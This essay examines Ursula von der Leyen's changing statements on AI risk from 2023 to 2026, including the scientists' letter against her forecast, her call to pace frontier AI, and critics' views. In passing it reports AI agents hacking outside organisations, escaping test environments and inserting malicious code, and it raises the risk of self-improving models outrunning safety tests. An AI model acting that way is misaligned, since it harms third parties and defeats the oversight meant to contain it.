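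Bengio, Amodei and Altman had all signed the CAIS statement. In 2023 von der Leyen had cited warnings about AI's dangers from its leading developers and scientists. Her Commission cited some of the same people in 2025 as evidence of how quickly AI was advancing.

### The scientists' letter

Seventy-three scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked von der Leyen on 10 November 2025 to retract the forecast (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, more than 200 had signed the request, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025).

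The signatories called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" in their letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces in part. They objected above all to its sources, describing the predictions of Amodei, Huang and Altman as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology". They did not mention Bengio, a university professor to whom this objection does not apply. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also argued that no empirical data supported the forecast, that it fed a financial bubble, and that such claims made it harder for Commission staff to judge the companies they regulate and buy from. Besides a retraction, they wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims carefully and seek independent scientific advice.

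In *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, Combs (2025) presented von der Leyen's remark as a statement about AI that surpasses people, although she had spoken only of AI approaching human reasoning. But Shrishak and Birhane had a better example from her Commission. In its 2025 AI Continent plan, the Commission says that the next frontier models should bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The expectation had therefore entered policy as well as her speech.

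A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said plans had to stay flexible because "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This kept the argument about the budget but withdrew much of the forecast, since von der Leyen's "we expect this to happen already next year" is plainly a prediction. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had earlier offered a similar reading in the discussion *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, suggesting that she was accepting experts' shorter timelines in general without making a forecast of her own.

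### How the forecast has held up

The year that von der Leyen named is now almost over, and she was right about the direction. The best AI models have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In these fields, AI has done more than "approach" human reasoning. The older date of 2050 looks far too late, and the claim that nothing supported an early date now looks wrong. The scientists' complaint about method is still fair, because a public authority should be able to show how it reached a forecast, even one that turns out to be right.

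Beyond that, the forecast is too vague to score. "Approach" sets no threshold, and "human reasoning" could mean the reasoning of an average adult or of an expert, on a written problem or in a job that lasts for months. Current models perform much less consistently in open-ended professional work than in mathematics, so the forecast could be called wrong if it means matching people at every kind of reasoning, or an understatement if it means only mathematics.

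### The State of the Union address of 2025

The theme of von der Leyen's State of the Union address on 10 September 2025 was "Europe's Independence Moment", and she wanted Europe to control the technologies its economy depends on. "A European AI is essential for our future independence," she said, adding that it would help to power industry and society, "from healthcare to defence". She did not return to the forecast of human-level reasoning in the AI passage of the speech.

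Von der Leyen mentioned a planned law on cloud computing and AI, and the gigafactories, which would help start-ups develop their next models. She said that later that day, the heads of large European technology companies would hand her a declaration committing them to invest in Europe's technological sovereignty. She also worried that young AI companies were turning to foreign investors as they grew because Europe had too little risk capital, and that jobs and wealth went with them.

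The danger von der Leyen described in this passage is dependence on others. She did not mention the AI Act, the safety of AI systems or the risk of losing control of them. She also did not define "European" AI, which could mean that the model has a European owner, runs in Europe or uses European chips.

She was still concerned about the harms of technology. In the same speech, she spoke about the effects of giving children unrestricted access to social media, as heise's *Resilience 2.0* reports. But that concern was about online platforms and parents' worries, and had little to do with the most capable AI models.

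### Whether she took back the warning

Von der Leyen neither repeated nor rejected the 2023 warning at Davos in 2024, in her programme for a second term, in Paris, at the budget conference or in the AI passage of the 2025 address. She did not say that the danger was unreal or exaggerated, that she had been wrong to quote the warning, or why she had stopped using it. These five statements were among her most prominent on AI in those two years, but she made many others, and an interview or a written answer to a member of Parliament could be more explicit.

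In her Paris speech, von der Leyen came closest to rejecting the extinction warning when she spoke of a shared consensus "that AI will be safe". She was describing what governments had agreed to aim for, and later in the speech she treated safety as something still to achieve. Taken literally, though, her words leave little room for a risk of extinction.

The May forecast makes it less likely that von der Leyen had quietly rejected the extinction warning. People often dismiss the risk of extinction because they think AI with human abilities is decades away, and she had just told her audience that it was near. By her own 2023 reasoning, a shorter timeline also strengthened the case for guardrails.

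The Digital Omnibus is weaker evidence of von der Leyen's views. Her Commission did not try to remove the duties for the most capable models, as it might have done if it thought the extreme risks imaginary. But it could have kept those duties whatever she believed, because they already applied and the case for a delay rested on missing standards for other systems.

Von der Leyen may have thought that the AI Act had dealt with the problem. Her 2024 programme suggests this, because it described Europe as already leading on AI safety before turning to innovation. This would explain why she stopped talking about the danger without denying it, though she did not say so herself.

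## The call to slow frontier AI, 2026

On 27 August 2026, von der Leyen was still presenting AI as a matter of competitiveness. In a speech to French employers in Paris (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, 2026), she said Draghi had "paved the way" for her policy. She spoke about complex rules, unfair competition from China, finance, the single market and energy. Gaveas (2026), in *Φον ντερ Λάιεν*, listed AI among the speech's six fronts of competitiveness. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, she backed calls to slow the most advanced AI.

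### Escaping agents and Amodei's essay

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, for example by writing and running code. During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and had worried developers before the address. Such cases gave politicians concrete examples to cite, which the CAIS statement of 2023 had not.

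On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that introduced the phrase "pace the frontier". *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its proposals. Amodei urged rival companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and ask Washington for an antitrust exemption, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

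Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed on 15 September, arguing that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. President Trump showed little sympathy for the warnings, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) presented von der Leyen's speech as a stand against him. Her position in September 2026 cannot be explained as following Washington, which is what some reporters had thought she was doing after her Paris speech of 2025.

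### The AI passage of the 2026 address

Von der Leyen began with the benefits of AI. According to B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026), she said AI was fast becoming a foundation of Europe's economy and security, and that Europe wanted to use it to improve society, quality of life and productivity.

*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called her language about the dangers "unusually stark". She warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She said that agents had escaped their environments or inserted malicious code, and that these cases were only the tip of the iceberg.

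She also said the dangers of self-improving models were becoming clearer. A model that helps design its successor could shorten the time between generations, and each new generation could shorten it further. Models might then advance faster than the tests and rules meant to keep them safe.

In one respect this went further than her 2023 speech, which quoted the extinction warning without describing how AI might cause a catastrophe. She now described possible causes but named no outcome on the scale of extinction. The AI section of the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its official list of quotations and initiatives from the address, does not mention extinction or her earlier speech, and neither do the long extracts in B.T.

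Von der Leyen then said the companies' chief executives were telling her that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", by which she presumably meant models that improve themselves. She concluded, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

Von der Leyen's practical proposal was for the EU to bring together the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to pace the frontier. As Stanciuc points out, she gave no date and named no companies. Soares and Jahangir understood her to mean American laboratories, while the Commission's list does not specify a country. The difference matters because some American officials and technology executives object that a slowdown could give China an advantage, and a meeting without Chinese developers would not address that objection.

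Von der Leyen also promised to work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on testing models, verification, early warning and AI security. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was a guest in the chamber, and she offered Canada a closer association with the EU, including a technology alliance. Some of this cooperation resembles the testing procedures and international alerts she had called for at Bletchley Park in 2023. Verification could matter most for a slowdown, because no company will hold back for long if it cannot check that its rivals are doing the same.

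### How far the companies' word goes

Von der Leyen had used this kind of argument in 2023, at the G20 and when she quoted the CAIS statement. Academics and other experts had also signed that statement, but in the key sentence of 2026 she relied only on chief executives.

They are useful witnesses because they know their unreleased models better than any regulator, and a slowdown could cost them revenue. But a leading company may also benefit from an agreement that stops others from catching up. The industry was also divided, since Zuckerberg had rejected the idea the day before. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen in 2025 had already objected to her reliance on such sources.

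Her case does not depend on the companies, however. The incidents with agents and the July warning about safeguards from the United Nations' independent scientific panel are better grounds for caution than the chief executives' opinions, though neither shows that a coordinated slowdown would work.

### What remained of the competitiveness agenda

The economy still came first in von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), where she called "kickstarting Europe's economy" the "number one priority" and again drew on the Draghi report's reasoning. She said that the Commission's twelve simplification packages would save companies around €17 billion a year, about twice the figure she had given a year earlier. In her speech to the French employers, she said that Parliament and Council had so far agreed six of the packages, worth €6 billion.

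Von der Leyen described herself as "an optimist" about AI's potential to benefit humanity "if we get it right". She argued that Europe would never unlock the possibilities of AI without addressing the risks. As in Paris, where she called safety good for business, she presented safety and growth as supporting each other, but she now wanted frontier AI to develop more slowly.

Most of the value, she said, lay in moving AI from the screen into factories, hospitals, farms, energy grids, self-driving cars and defence. She promised initiatives in November for fields where Europe has the data and industrial AI has large potential:

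- health
- transport
- farming and food
- advanced manufacturing
- defence and space

Member states, members of the European Parliament, industry and entrepreneurs were to be invited to join. Von der Leyen cited the gigafactories as an example of what Europe had already done, although the EU had opened the call for tenders only weeks before.

Her most disputed claim was that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to Europe's independence. The shift is smaller than the two quotations suggest, since she had already stressed industrial uses in Paris. But she also insisted in that speech that leadership at the frontier was "still up for grabs", and by September 2026 she was preparing Europe to do without it.

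This fits well with the call for a slowdown. Few of the companies that would have to slow down are European, so Europe would lose little in the short term, and its industries would have more time to adopt existing models. That made the position easier to take in Brussels than in Washington, though it does not make her concern insincere.

### The dispute over European frontier models

European technology companies disagreed openly about the claim in October. 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Politico report, says that von der Leyen and several company founders wanted Europe to stop trying to catch up with the leading American developers. In September she had been more cautious, saying that Europe could profit without leading but not telling anyone to stop trying.

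Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, answered with an essay whose title presented a choice between building and surrendering. He argued that a Europe that only built applications on foreign models would get what others left over and run up a serious trade imbalance. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, pointed to software engineering, where companies now spend on AI models some of the money that used to pay engineers. If the models are American, part of that money leaves Europe.

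Max Junestrand, the head of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, sided with von der Leyen. He said that trying to build a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now felt very unrealistic, and that public and private money should go into creating value with the technology. The two companies' positions match their interests fairly closely, since Mistral sells models and Legora sells an application.

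The better argument against von der Leyen is that Europe needs expertise that comes from working at the frontier. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that this experience builds up over time and includes the ability to evaluate AI systems. She does not think Europe has to win the race to build ever larger models, but says it needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep an advantage in applying them. Expertise also matters for safety, because if Europe wants to supervise frontier models, it needs people who understand how companies build them, and many of those people learn this by building models themselves.

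Europe is still pursuing such models. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is training one that will be open to all of Europe and support all the EU's official languages. Commission policy, which also includes the gigafactories, remains more ambitious than von der Leyen's sentence would require.

### The critics' objections

Business groups responded mostly favorably to the speech. Sofie Carsten Nielsen of the Confederation of Danish Industry told Ritzau, the news agency behind B.T.'s report, that she was pleased to see attention to innovation as well as regulation. The employers' group in the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, welcomed the focus on competitiveness but said that companies would judge von der Leyen by what she delivered, according to the committee's *Employers' Group welcomes competitiveness focus of 2026 State of the Union* (2026).

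Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, said that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". This is true of the phrase, which was four days old, but less true of the policy. Von der Leyen seems to have accepted Amodei's diagnosis, but she offered talks about how to help rather than his most specific remedies, resident evaluators and an antitrust exemption.

One of those remedies directly concerns the Commission, which enforces EU competition law. That law prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development, unless they meet the conditions for an exemption. A US exemption would not protect the laboratories in Europe, so clear guidance from the Commission on what they may agree with each other would be a practical way to support pacing.

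Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after her Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". The timing supports him. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes changes that took effect only seven weeks before she called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". The Digital Omnibus did not change the duties for the most capable models, however, so Vranken's good case against her general record on digital rules is weaker when applied to the models she wanted to slow.

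De Backer (2026), in *State of the European Union*, objects to the speech as a whole. In his view, von der Leyen repeatedly chose growth and speed over protective limits. The AI passage is at least a partial exception, because in it she argued for less speed.

The most substantial criticism came from Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He welcomed her directness but said that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

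In the same address, von der Leyen gave such an answer on children's use of social media. Her planned law, which was also expected to cover AI chatbots, would require platforms to prove that they are safe for children. She did not propose the same burden of proof for developers of frontier models, although she feared greater harm from those models.

### The powers the Commission already has

The AI Act addresses much of this criticism. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which took effect in August, allow the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and to order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

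Von der Leyen was inviting companies to talk about a voluntary slowdown while the Commission could already force them to act on some of the same dangers. The law provides for part of the independent evaluation that Uuk wanted, but it does not define in advance which capabilities are too dangerous to build, so his objection about red lines still applies.

These powers are also weakest where von der Leyen saw the greatest danger. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. It may therefore not cover an agent that breaks out of a test, or a model that a laboratory uses only internally to build the next one. The Commission could argue that the preamble expects developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, but a company could contest that reading in court.

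By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, in what Euronews called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The same report raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. If it does not, a meeting with the laboratories is one of the few ways the Commission can influence what happens before release, at least until Parliament and the Council change the law.

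At their summit in Dublin on 13 November, the EU's national leaders debated the benefits and dangers of AI and discussed how to strengthen Europe's AI industry while dealing with the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).
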